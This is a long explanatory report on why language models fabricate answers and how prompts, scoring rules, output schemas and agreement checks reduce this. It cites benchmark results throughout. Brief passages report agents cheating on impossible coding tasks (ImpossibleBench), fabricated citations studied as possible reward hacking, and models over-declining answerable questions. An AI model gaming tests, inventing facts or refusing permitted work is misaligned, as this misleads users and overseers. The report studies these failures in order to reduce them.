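# Prompt and workflow techniques that reduce fabricated answers from language models

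## Why models invent answers, and how the problem is measured

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. They answer many questions correctly but sometimes make things up, such as a court case that never existed or a co-author who didn't work on the paper. Researchers call this hallucination. A *fabricated answer* here means a plausible statement, presented as fact, that is false or unsupported by the material the user supplied. Most users cannot retrain a model, but they control the prompt (the text they send it) and what happens to the output, and both affect how often a fabricated answer gets through.

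In November 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for (*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, 2026). ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". Claude answered "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", which doesn't fit the initials, and said the fund was listed on the New York Stock Exchange. One real expansion is the Production Guild of Great Britain. None of the chatbots searched the web, and none *declined*. Declining means giving no definite answer, whether by saying "I don't know", asking where the letters came from, or, for other questions, pointing out a false premise.

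### Where the invented facts come from

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. The probability of a whole sentence is the product of these steps:

p(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer adjusts the model to give high probability to a very large body of existing text. Nobody has labeled the sentences in that text as true or false. The model learns the format of a birthday (a day and a month) much more reliably than it learns any one person's birthday.

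OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) uses an analogy to explain why models learn spelling more easily than one-off facts. With enough labelled photographs, a program can learn to tell cats from dogs, but no number of photographs will teach it to work out a pet's birthday, because nothing in the picture predicts the date. Models rarely misspell because the same spelling patterns recur everywhere, whereas one-off facts, like the birthdays, can't be predicted from patterns.

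Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, turned this into a theorem, and the 2026 paper extends it to models that receive questions and are able to decline. For arbitrary facts, and for a model fresh from pretraining, the result is roughly:

share of responses that are fabricated ≥ share of training facts that appear exactly once

If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even when every date in the data is correct. The share of facts that appear once matters because it gives an estimate, using a method that goes back to Alan Turing, of how much the data leaves out. When many birthdays appear only once, many more don't appear at all. A model that imitates its training text will tend to give a date for those missing birthdays too, because the text usually gives one, and 364 of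 the 365 possible dates are wrong. Models seldom get capital cities wrong, because the training data mentions them many times.

The exact bound subtracts a few corrections. One is about half a percentage point for birthdays, and another shrinks as the training data grows. A third is for miscalibration, the gap between the model's probabilities and real frequencies. (A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about three in ten of the days with a 30% forecast.) Pretraining pushes a model towards good calibration, so this correction should start out small. Later training can make it so large that the bound no longer limits how low the fabrication rate can go. A program that replied "I don't know" to everything would never fabricate. The theorem therefore explains why a pretrained model tends to invent answers, but it doesn't set a minimum fabrication rate for a finished chatbot.

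The experimental support is decent, though much of it comes from tiny models. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) trained simple word-pair predictors on facts about films and varied the share of facts that appeared only once. As that share rose from 0 to 100%, fabrication rose from about 0 to about 50%. That is half of what the formula suggests before adjusting for calibration, but calibration also got worse as one-off facts became more common, and the bound allows for this. Fabrication also rose with the share of one-off facts in small transformers, the type of network behind today's chatbots, which they trained on made-up biographies.

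Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026) tested full-sized models less directly in *Dreaming Up Authors*. They gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the titles and years of 9,108 scientific papers and asked who wrote them, using citation counts as a stand-in for how often each paper appears in training data. They scored wrong and missing names as a share of all the names in either the model's list or the correct one. For papers with at most two citations, the score exceeded 98% in all three models. For the most cited papers, it fell to about 36% for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 and 17% for Claude. The prompt required a list of names and gave no option to decline, so these numbers overstate how much a chatbot would fabricate in ordinary use.

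In the same study, Zhong and colleagues also showed GPT-4o four complete author lists and asked it to pick the right one. It reached 79% accuracy after correction for chance, even on the least cited papers. The score dropped when the wrong lists contained real collaborators of the first author, but stayed far above chance. Some of what looks like missing knowledge is therefore apparently a failure to recall, and asking differently could in principle recover part of it.

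### Why accuracy tests reward a guess

Developers train models further after pretraining, partly to remove fabrication, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests used to compare the resulting models encourage it. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or for declining to answer. A random guess at someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point. Because a guess can gain a point but never lose one, a model that always guesses will outscore an equally knowledgeable one that admits ignorance.

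The paper's main illustration uses two OpenAI models and SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The models received each question once on its own and once with an added line explaining that only correct answers earn credit, so they should make their best guess.

| Model and prompt | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, question alone | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, question alone | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
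| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

In the first comparison, o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini but also gives more than three and a half times as many wrong answers. When both models are told to guess, GPT-5-mini scores slightly higher, which suggests that o4-mini's advantage came mostly from guessing more often rather than from greater knowledge.

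The table also shows that the instruction to guess cut the share of questions GPT-5-mini declined by about 62 percentage points. Right answers rose by about 6 points and wrong answers by about 56, so roughly one in ten of the additional guesses was correct. GPT-5-mini had mostly been declining questions it would have answered wrongly. One added line in the prompt was enough to undo this, and a different line might instead reduce wrong answers.

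The problem extends beyond SimpleQA. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that only WildBench gives any credit for expressing uncertainty. Even WildBench's grading instructions may rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains fabrications. Developers use such scores to choose data, methods and finished models, so they can end up favoring guesses over admissions of uncertainty without intending to.

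It is harder to establish that this incentive causes the fabrication. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) tested twelve versions of open models, taken from different stages of training, on 900 questions about law, science and medicine. Fabricated citations rose from 4.8% before the later training stages to 56.7% after them. Asking for citations raised the rate sharply in the later versions but not in the three original ones, and a crude scorer that looked only at surface features of the citations rated the later versions' output higher 86% of the time. These results fit the incentive account. However, Naboulsi had also predicted, before collecting any data, that the rise would be concentrated where the incentive to fabricate was strongest, and it wasn't. The other results could also be explained by models following instructions and producing sources because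 the user asked for them. Settling the question would take an experiment that changes the reward during training.

For someone writing prompts, the distinction matters less than it might seem. Either way, a request that presupposes an answer tends to get one.

### Answers from memory, answers from documents, and questions with no answer

Without a web search, a model can only answer a question like the one about PGGB from memory. Whether it can do so correctly depends on what it retained from training, and the conversation contains nothing the user can check the answer against. The useful techniques are to let the model decline, to penalize wrong answers, or to look the fact up elsewhere.

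When the user supplies a contract, search results or a patient's notes and asks about them, the test becomes whether the documents support the answer. An unsupported statement counts as a fabricated answer even if it is true. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) applies this test strictly. When the supplied text is unreliable and the model should decline, the paper counts any answer as a failure, even one that matches the correct answer. Methods that tie each claim to a passage apply only when the model has been given a text to cite.

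Some questions have no available answer. For example, a person's birthday may never have been published, the question may assume an event that never took place, or the document may not cover the point. Better recall doesn't help with these questions, and any definite answer is a fabrication. Naboulsi built a third of the 900 questions this way and separated them from questions about obscure but real works, because the honest response differs between the two types even though a model may be equally unable to give a correct citation for either.

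*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that ten small open models had internal information about whether a question was answerable, but didn't always use it. Just before the first word of each response, the study compared the model's strongest candidate for opening an answer with its strongest candidate for opening a phrase like "I don't know". The gap between the two separated answerable from unanswerable questions better than chance in every model, both for questions with no definite answer and for questions about documents that lacked the needed passage. Even so, the models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions on average (range 11% to 41%). A small classifier that read the relevant internal parts decided whether to answer 12.2 percentage points more accurately than the model's own leaning did. Ordinary users can't read a model's internals,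 but the result gives some reason to think that outside influence, such as a prompt, could change the decision.

### Accuracy, error rate, hallucination rate and net score

Suppose a model receives 100 questions, gets 50 right and 20 wrong, and declines 30. Four measures describe the outcome.

| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | right answers ÷ all questions | 50 ÷ 100 = 50% |
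| Error rate | wrong answers ÷ all questions | 20 ÷ 100 = 20% |
| Hallucination rate | wrong answers ÷ questions not answered correctly | 20 ÷ 50 = 40% |
| Net score | percentage right − percentage wrong | 50 − 20 = 30 |

The hallucination rate is the share of a model's failures in which it answered wrongly when it could have declined. People misread it as the chance that a particular answer is wrong, which in the example is about 29%, because the model answered 70 questions and got 20 of them wrong. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) defines the rate this way. It tests models on 6,000 expert-level questions without documents or tools, with a prompt stating that declining is better than a wrong answer. It counts partly correct answers as failures but not as wrong answers.

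The formula gives a hallucination rate of about 25% for GPT-5-mini and 97% for o4-mini on SimpleQA when the prompt contains only the question. Their net scores are −4.8 and −56.2. When GPT-5-mini is told to guess, its hallucination rate rises to 98%. Since the model's knowledge hasn't changed, a hallucination rate is not very informative without the prompt used to measure it.

Other sources use "hallucination rate" for different quantities. OpenAI uses "rate of hallucination" for what this report calls the error rate. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) uses "hallucination rate" for how often a model answers when it should have declined. *KGHaluBench* (2026) calculates the rate as a share of all responses, and reports rates of 30.0% and 58.7% for two models that were equally accurate, at 38.8%. Those two rates can be compared with each other, and the first is lower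 because that model declined much more often, but neither can be compared with rates from AA-Omniscience.

Net score is attractive because it is a single number that penalizes guessing. It subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one, which suits some tasks but is absurd for others, such as reading the load limit of a lift. A model can also rank well by declining every question. It would score zero, which Jackson and colleagues note would have placed fourth among the 36 models they tested.

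None of the four measures isolates *over-declining*, which means declining a question that the model would have answered correctly. The count of declined questions includes both these and the ones the model was right to decline. To separate them, one can run the same questions again with an instruction to guess, as in the SimpleQA comparison. GPT-5-mini gained roughly 6 points there, which gives an idea of how many correct answers its caution had withheld. For questions about documents, *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* uses a simpler method. It labels in advance which questions the text can answer, then counts unnecessary refusals separately from answers the model should have withheld.

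### Where one can intervene

The prompt is the first place to reduce invented answers. The user can include an *exit option*, an explicit instruction or answer choice that lets the model decline, and can state the penalty for a wrong answer, as Kalai and colleagues did in an experiment with four larger models. A passing "if you know" may be too weak. In the preprint *Why language models hallucinate*, a model asked to give Adam Kalai's birthday only if it knew the date gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

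During a task, the user can have the model copy out the relevant passages before using them, or split the task into steps and check each output before the next step uses it. This mostly helps with documents and long tasks, where an early fabrication can carry into later work. Once the model has answered, the user can have the same model review the answer, compare it with a second attempt made without seeing the first, check it against outside sources, or ask a person to review it. A review takes extra time and money, but it can catch a fabricated answer that the prompt failed to prevent if the reviewer has some way to tell that the answer is wrong.

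## Giving the model explicit permission to decline

A single sentence can give a model permission to decline. *Reduce hallucinations*, a guide from Claude's developer, Anthropic, recommends explicitly allowing the model to admit uncertainty. It says this "can drastically reduce false information" but gives no measurements. Its example prompt includes a report on one company's possible purchase of another and asks Claude, as a mergers and acquisitions adviser, to analyze the financial projections, integration risks and regulatory hurdles. The prompt ends by telling Claude to say "I don't have enough information to confidently assess this" if it is unsure about any aspect or the report lacks necessary information.

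That last sentence names two conditions for declining and gives the exact words to use. Because it covers "any aspect", Claude can decline to assess the regulatory hurdles and still analyze the projections. The unsuccessful request for Adam Kalai's birthday "only if you know" also set a condition, but it didn't tell the model what to write instead of a date.

### Naming the conditions

"If you're unsure" is the most obvious condition to attach to permission to decline, but it may be one of the weakest. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (Kim and Jung, 2026) tested models on 1,118 multiple-choice mathematics problems with the correct option removed. The models could pick a remaining option or reply ABSTAIN. Every prompt stated that a wrong pick would lose a point and that abstaining would not. One version added nothing to this, another also told the model to abstain when it was uncertain,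 and a third told it to abstain when none of the listed options was valid.

The table shows the percentage of problems on which each model picked a wrong option, counting only those it had solved in every run while the correct option was still there. Ignorance of the mathematics therefore doesn't explain the failures.

| Model | Penalty only | Abstain if uncertain | Abstain if no option is valid |
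|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 23.5 | 21.5 | 12.8 |
| GPT-5-nano | 23.4 | 20.8 | 15.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 41.1 | 48.2 | 27.6 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 75.7 | 65.0 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 31.2 | 32.5 | 9.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 21.7 | 22.8 | 13.6 |

The uncertainty instruction lowered wrong picks only from 36% to 35% on average across the six models, and wrong picks went up in three of them. The instruction that named the actual problem lowered the average to 21%. A plausible reason is that "if uncertain" relies on the model's estimate of its own confidence, whereas a model that has worked out the answer can check whether it is on the list.

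Every problem in this comparison lacked a correct option, so the comparison didn't test whether the sharper instruction also makes models decline questions they could answer. Even with the best of the three instructions, GPT-5 picked a wrong option on 10% of the problems it had previously solved, and Claude Sonnet 5 on 19%. GPT-5-mini did so on 42% in a smaller set of questions from many subjects.

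Ordinary questions can go wrong in more ways than multiple-choice questions, where the person writing the prompt knows what might be missing. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) sorts unanswerable questions into six situations, which make a good checklist for deciding which conditions to name in the prompt. The table's examples come from that paper, and the last column shows how often Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024, declined when it should have.

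| Situation | Example | What to request in place of a direct answer | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | Which country will host the 2050 Olympics? | A statement that nobody knows yet | 79% |
| False premise | When did George Orwell write *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer*? | A correction of the mistaken assumption | 53% |
| Stale information | What is the audience score of a TV show's latest season? | The last known figure with its date, or a warning that it may have changed | 95% |
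| Subjective question | Who is the most innovative living inventor? | The main views, and what the choice depends on | 73% |
| Missing context | A vet prescribed 5 mg of a drug per kg; how much should the dog get? | A request for the dog's weight | 69% |
| Unclear intent | When did "we" last miss the college basketball tournament? | A question about which team the user means | 82% |

Kirichenko and colleagues count all of these replies as declining, including partial answers with a clear caveat. They note that the categories overlap and leave some cases out. A prompt rarely needs to cover all six categories. For example, a tool that extracts dates from contracts will get few questions about great inventors but many that assume a clause the contract doesn't have.

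Questions with false premises deserve particular attention because wrong answers to them can look ordinary. When a question assumed that Orwell wrote *Tom Sawyer*, which is by Mark Twain, a small model called OLMo 7B gave 1938 and 1939 as the years he started and finished the book, and named publishers in New York and London.

The supplied document can also contain a false premise. In Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, Eyal Klang, a physician who heads generative AI at the Icahn School of Medicine, warns that current systems "can treat confident medical language as true by default". A model can then repeat a made-up recommendation from a discharge note as if it were standard care. Telling the model to rely only on the supplied text does not prevent this and might make it worse. If the documents may contain errors, the prompt should ask the model to flag statements that conflict with each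 other or with well-established facts.

### Choosing the words the model returns

Giving the model a fixed phrase for declining makes those replies easy to find. A program can search a thousand replies for "NOT IN LEASE", but it would miss some refusals if the model worded them freely. Kirichenko and colleagues let models decline in their own words, so they needed a second language model to identify the replies that declined. That model classified 88% of a hand-labelled sample correctly.

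The wording of the option to decline also affects how often a model chooses it. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, gave 17 models medical multiple-choice questions that replaced the correct answer with an exit option. On complex real cases from a medical journal, GPT-5.2 chose the exit option over 50% of the time when the option was "None of the Above", 25% when it was "I don't know", and 20% when it was "I need assistance". Otherwise, it picked a wrong answer. The three phrases ranked in the same order on average across all 17 models.

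Guo and colleagues suspect that models decline less readily when the wording gives them less authority. At least part of the gap could also arise because a model that has ruled out every option, or reached a different diagnosis, can truthfully choose "None of the Above", while "I don't know" would understate what it has worked out. Under either explanation, it seems sensible to word the option to decline as a statement about the material, such as "The report does not state this", and to keep "I don't know" for questions the model must answer from memory. It is uncertain whether the effect carries over from multiple choice to free text.

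Adding an "I don't know" option alongside "None of the Above" doesn't reliably help. Guo and colleagues tested this, telling models to choose "I don't know" when they weren't certain enough to make a diagnosis. On average, models chose it for 5% to 9% of questions, depending on the test. On the journal cases, only four of the 17 models shifted towards it as expected. Some models picked more wrong answers once it was available. When GPT-5.2 reasoned step by step, its wrong answers rose by 7% on exam-style questions but fell by 6% on the journal cases.

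### Asking for the missing information

A bare refusal may be accurate and still not help the user proceed. In *Can you prompt LLMs to admit when they don't know the answer?*, Shaw (2025) told GPT-4o to reply with a shrugging emoji whenever it didn't know the answer. When Shaw then asked for a ten-line program that calculates tides in three places, it replied with the emoji. Without the emoji instruction, GPT-4o had written a program that gave every location the same sine wave. The emoji was less misleading than the program but also less informative, because the reply with the program had mentioned that real predictions need outside data.

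Shaw's other trial went better. In the card game Set, players look for three cards that are either all the same or all different in each feature. Shaw photographed a layout and asked several models to find a set. GPT-4, GPT-4o and two Gemini models all answered wrongly, in some cases with cards that weren't in the photo. Shaw then asked GPT-4o again and added, "If you're not able to answer this question reliably, tell me." This time it replied that it couldn't read the cards accurately enough, and offered to find the set if Shaw typed out each card's features. The suggestion was workable, since Shaw had already written a short program that found a set from such a list in milliseconds.

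These are single conversations with models that are now old, and Shaw also saw a model decline a question it had previously answered. The conversations still illustrate why the prompt should ask for more than a refusal. It can tell the model to ask for missing information if the user can supply it, and otherwise to suggest where to look. *KGHaluBench* calls this "constructive abstention" and recommends it partly because some of the models it tested declined so often. GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half the questions.

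One can also ask for a reason. The exit clause in *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), a test of models that work with images as well as text, has the model say "I Don't Know" and then explain why it is unsure. An explanation such as "page 4 is missing" gives the user something to fix. (The same clause claims that the user will go to prison if the model makes mistakes, so a before-and-after test of it can't isolate the effect of the exit option.)

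For an agent, a model that carries out a task over many steps, the equivalent is permission to stop and report that the task can't be done. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) illustrates why agents need this permission. It gave leading models coding tasks that they could complete only by cheating, and the models frequently cheated.

### System prompt or question

Developers can place an exit option in the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before the conversation starts) or beside the individual question. Kirichenko and colleagues put theirs in the system prompt, while Anthropic's merger example puts it in the user's message, after the report. Shaw put it in the system prompt for the tides example and in the question itself for the cards example. Nobody seems to have published a direct comparison of the two placements, so developers have to choose based on convenience and common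 sense.

Rules that apply to every question, such as the fixed phrase and the model's knowledge cutoff date, belong in the system prompt. Conditions that depend on the task fit better beside the question, where the writer can specify what might be missing. With a long document, the order in Anthropic's example also puts the permission to decline right before the model starts writing, which may help, though that is a guess.

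An older page, Anthropic's *Minimizing hallucinations*, recommends a "way out" especially for fact-based questions rather than analytical ones. The distinction is useful when writing a system prompt that covers both. A signing date is either in the contract or not, but an assessment of integration risks is never certain, so a model broadly told to decline when unsure could decline every such request. For analytical work, it makes more sense to name the inputs without which an assessment would be worthless.

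### Exit options in forms and structured data

Many applications ask the model for output that another program will read. The output is usually JSON, which stores data as named fields, and a schema specifies which fields must appear and what values each can take. If the schema has no value that means "no evidence", a model that finds no evidence has to break the format or invent an answer.

*PhantomFill* (2026) tested cases in which the honest answer was that there was no evidence, and changed only the output format. When fields were required and gave no option to decline, GPT-5.5 and all nine open models in the study invented an answer in 100% of trials. When every field accepted the value "insufficient_evidence", GPT-5.5 used it every time and Anthropic's Opus model nearly every time. Adding an instruction without adding this option was much less effective, and made no difference in four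 of the six models tested.

The type of field also mattered. GPT-5.5 invented a customer sentiment in 20 of 20 trials when it had to choose from a fixed list. In free-text fields for customer quotes, it invented nothing in 20 trials and wrote disclaimers instead. A person would understand these disclaimers, but a program might store them as the customers' own words, so text fields need an exit value too.

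For a form about a lease, the field for the end date could accept a date or null, the standard JSON value for "empty". The field for whether pets are allowed could accept "yes", "no" or "not_stated". Requiring every field to appear, even when its value is null, helps because a missing rent field doesn't show whether the model found no rent in the document or left the field out by mistake. *ExtractBench* (2026), a test of models that extract data from documents, distinguishes fields that hold a value, fields that are explicitly null and fields that are absent from the output. Leaving out a field whose value is in the document is an omission, while supplying a value when the correct entry is null is a fabrication.

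Some values shouldn't pass through the model at all. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* describes a system for hospitals in Taiwan that summarized patient records for the next shift. In early testing, the model sometimes produced an average body temperature that nobody had recorded. The developers rewrote the prompts to forbid new values and required a nurse to check and confirm each note. They considered the remaining risk clinically unacceptable, so they stopped using the model for vital signs and displayed them directly from the record. They kept it for summarizing radiology and examination reports, where it seemed more reliable.

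### Building a prompt line by line

Suppose a small business wants to move out early, so it gives a model its lease and asks, "How much notice does the break clause require, and what will it cost us to leave in March?" The question assumes that the lease has a break clause, which lets a tenant end a lease before its full term. It also doesn't specify the year, and the cost may depend on the current rent, which the lease might not contain. The model could fill each gap with a typical figure, such as six months' notice, and the answer would look reasonable.

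The following lines turn the request into a stronger prompt.

| Added line | What it is for |
|---|---|
| "Answer from the lease below, and treat the two questions separately." | The model can answer one question and decline the other. |
| "If the lease has no break clause, tell me so first." | This covers the false premise, and names it precisely. |
| "If the lease doesn't state something I ask for, write NOT IN LEASE." | The model can check this condition against the text, and a person or program can search for the phrase. |
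| "If the cost depends on a fact I haven't given you, ask me for it. Don't assume a value." | The missing year or rent leads to a question for the user, not to an invented total. |
| "If a clause has two reasonable readings, give me both." | The model doesn't silently choose one reading and present it as settled. |
| "Where the lease does answer the question, answer it directly." | This is meant to limit over-declining. |

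Two of the six situations don't apply here. Nothing is a matter of taste, and stale information matters only if the rent is tied to something that changes, such as an inflation index. In that case, the prompt writer could add a line asking the model to give the date of any index figure it uses.

The evidence for the prompt's lines varies. Kim and Jung's results support naming the exact problem, and Guo and colleagues' results support using a phrase about the document rather than an admission of ignorance. The last line is mostly common sense, although the system prompt in *AbstentionBench* ends similarly, by reminding the model that it is "first and foremost" a helpful assistant. Including several exit options in one prompt could also cause the instability that Guo and colleagues observed. However, their two options differed mainly in how certain the model was, while these differ in what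 the lease contains, so they should be easier to tell apart. No study has tested this prompt, so anyone adapting it should try it on a few leases whose contents they know.

### How much a system prompt helps

Kirichenko and colleagues ran the broadest test of telling models they may decline to answer. They gathered 20 datasets with over 35,000 unanswerable questions, mixed with answerable ones. They made three of the datasets by deleting necessary facts from ordinary mathematics and science problems. The 20 models they tested date from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest.

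The best model on average, Qwen 2.5 32B, declined 71% of the questions it should have declined, and GPT-4o declined 69%. Model size made almost no difference. The versions of Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters declined 66%, 64% and 68%. The kind of question mattered far more. Some models declined nearly every time in one dataset of unknowable facts, but models hardly ever declined in a dataset of medical questions from which the researchers had removed the patient's details.

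They then tried a system prompt, adapted from earlier work by other researchers, that covers most of the six situations. It instructs the model to reply "I don't know" rather than guess when the evidence is insufficient, and to ask for clarification when a question is nonsensical, underspecified, or based on wrong assumptions. The prompt also gives the date of the model's last update, rules out personal opinions, and allows the model to choose from a list of answers only if it has enough information.

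The prompt made both ordinary and reasoning models decline more often, without significantly increasing how often they declined unnecessarily. Kirichenko and colleagues show the gain in charts and don't give a single number for it. They also doubt that a prompt can fix the models' underlying weakness in reasoning about uncertainty. Because the prompt contains many instructions, the result doesn't show which of them caused the increase.

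*Dr. No* (2026) later tested models on questions about images, with and without a system prompt that explicitly encouraged refusal, and the results were less promising. On one set of questions, the prompt substantially improved results on the unanswerable ones, but accuracy on the answerable ones fell sharply. On another set, the average improved, apparently because the models had become more cautious about everything. A rise in declined answers alone is therefore weak evidence that permission to decline works. The difference from *AbstentionBench* could come from the prompt's wording, the models or the images.

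### Reasoning models

Developers train reasoning models to write out a long chain of working before the final answer. Kirichenko and colleagues found that this working often revealed that information was missing, but the models answered anyway. They compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models that developers had built them from.

| Ordinary model → reasoning model | Declined when it should have | Accuracy on answerable questions |
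|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B → s1.1 32B | 71% → 43% | 75% → 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B → DeepSeek R1 Distill 70B | 66% → 46% | 78% → 81% |

The rate of declining fell by 24 percentage points on average, which is the paper's main result. One problem asked how fast the top of a ladder was sliding down a wall, but the researchers had deleted the rest of the question. In its working, s1.1 wrote several times that the ladder's length was missing and that no other speed was given. It tried different lengths, worked backwards from the multiple-choice options, and finally answered 6√2 meters per second.

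The test set-up may account for some of the fall. When s1.1 had used up its space for reasoning, the researchers added the words "Final Answer:" to make it conclude, which is a bit like a required form field with no option for "unknown". When they gave s1.1 more room to reason, it became more accurate on answerable questions, but its performance at declining stayed level or got worse. OpenAI's o1 didn't show a steady trend. On one set of science questions, it declined 63% of the time at low reasoning effort, 78% at medium and 60% at high.

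*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested reasoning models from six families against their ordinary counterparts, with results consistent with the original comparison. The reasoning models tended to do worse on questions they should have declined than on questions they could answer, and they reasoned at length about questions that called for a quick refusal. Overall, the ordinary models were better at declining than at answering, though four of the six pairs accounted for this. Someone whose documents often lack the answer therefore has a reason to try the same exit option on an ordinary model too, even if the reasoning model scores higher on answerable questions.

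## Telling the model what a wrong answer costs

Permission to decline leaves open how sure a model needs to be before it answers. "Only answer if you're sure" could reasonably mean 60% sure in a pub quiz and 99.9% sure for the dose of a drug, and the model has to guess which the user means. Developers' own rules can leave this unclear too. Kalai and colleagues note that OpenAI's published specification for its models only ranks the outcomes, with a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. Whether a guess is worth making depends on how much better or worse each outcome is than the others, and a scoring rule specifies this in numbers, as an exam does when it deducts marks for wrong answers.

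### Working out the threshold

Suppose a right answer scores 1, declining scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −L, where L is the penalty. If the model has probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is:

p × 1 − (1 − p) × L

Answering pays when this is above zero. Multiplying out gives p + pL > L, and dividing both sides by 1 + L gives:

p > L / (1 + L)

The right-hand side is the *correctness threshold*, t. Answering is better than declining when the probability of being right is above t. The last column of the table shows the value of a guess when the model is 60% confident.

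| Penalty L | Threshold t | Expected score at 60% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +0.6 |
| 1 | 50% | +0.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 |

With L = 3, a guess with a 0.6 chance of being right has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should decline to answer. With L = 1, the expected score rises to 0.2, so the model should answer.

One can choose L by estimating how many right answers it would take to make up for one wrong one. If a right answer about a lease saves 20 minutes of reading and a wrong one takes an hour to sort out, L is 3. One can also start from a confidence threshold t and calculate L = t / (1 − t). Demanding 99% certainty implies that one wrong answer does as much harm as 99 right ones do good. That is sometimes true, but a model that followed the demand literally would decline to answer almost every question.

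### Two ways to word the rule

The prompt can penalize errors or give partial credit for declining. In the credit version, a right answer scores 1, declining scores t and a wrong answer scores 0. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering scores p on average, so it should answer when p is above t. At 60% confidence and a 75% threshold, answering would score 0.6 on average and declining would score 0.75, so the model should decline. The credit version leads to the same decision as the penalty version because the two differ only in scale.

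| Version | Possible wording for a 75% threshold |
|---|---|
| Penalty for errors | "A correct answer scores 1 point, 'I don't know' scores 0, and a wrong answer loses 3 points. Answer only if you are more than 75% likely to be correct." |
| Credit for declining | "A correct answer earns full credit, a wrong answer earns none, and 'I don't know' earns 75% credit. Answer only if you are more than 75% likely to be correct." |

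Kalai and colleagues used the credit version because they thought its incentive was easier to understand. A small comparison suggested that the penalty version works about as well.

Unlike both wordings above, the prompt in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) leaves the model to calculate how confident it should be before answering. It lists the points for a correct, incorrect or refused answer to a multiple-choice question, asks for the highest possible score, and lets the model refuse by replying with the letter N. One setting gives 1 point for a right answer and deducts 8 for a wrong one, so if refusing scores zero, the model should answer only when it is more than 89% confident. Another gives 8 points and deducts 1, which lowers that threshold to 11%. A random pick from four options is right 25% of the time, so under the second setting a model should never refuse.

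Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, reports that leading models refused more often as the penalty for wrong answers grew, but their choices about when to answer fell short of the best possible score. They chose better when the prompts split the work into answering, estimating confidence and calculating the expected score. This is a reason to state the confidence threshold for answering as well as the points.

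### The four-model experiment

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested the credit version on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, all reasoning models. Each model answered the 4,326 SimpleQA questions with no scoring rule, and again with a rule equivalent to L = 0, 1, 3 or 9.

They also tested an agreement check. The model answers the question twice, without seeing its first answer the second time. It then sees the question and both answers, and judges whether the answers are consistent. The user gets the first answer if they are, and "I don't know" otherwise. The idea is that invented details tend to change between attempts, like the three different birthdays a model gave for Adam Kalai. The check won't catch a mistake that the model makes both times.

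The table shows the scores at L = 1, which are net scores (right minus wrong) written as fractions.

| Model | Question alone | Rule stated | Agreement check alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Stating the rule helped every model, though it barely helped Gemini. The agreement check helped Gemini and GPT-5 more than the rule did, and helped the other two about as much. Using both worked best for every model. The rule only adds a line to the prompt, while the check takes three requests instead of one.

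For the runs without a stated rule, the error rates can also be calculated from the published scores. The model doesn't know the penalty in these runs, so the same answers can be scored with any value of L. The score at L = 0 is the accuracy, and subtracting the score at L = 1 from it gives the share of wrong answers. For GPT-5, that is 0.49 − 0.05 = 44% for single answers and 0.42 − 0.28 = 14% with the agreement check. The other figures below come from the same subtraction and could be off by about a percentage point because of rounding.

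| Model | Right: one answer → two that agree | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 1% → 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 7% → 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 4% → 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 33% → 46% |

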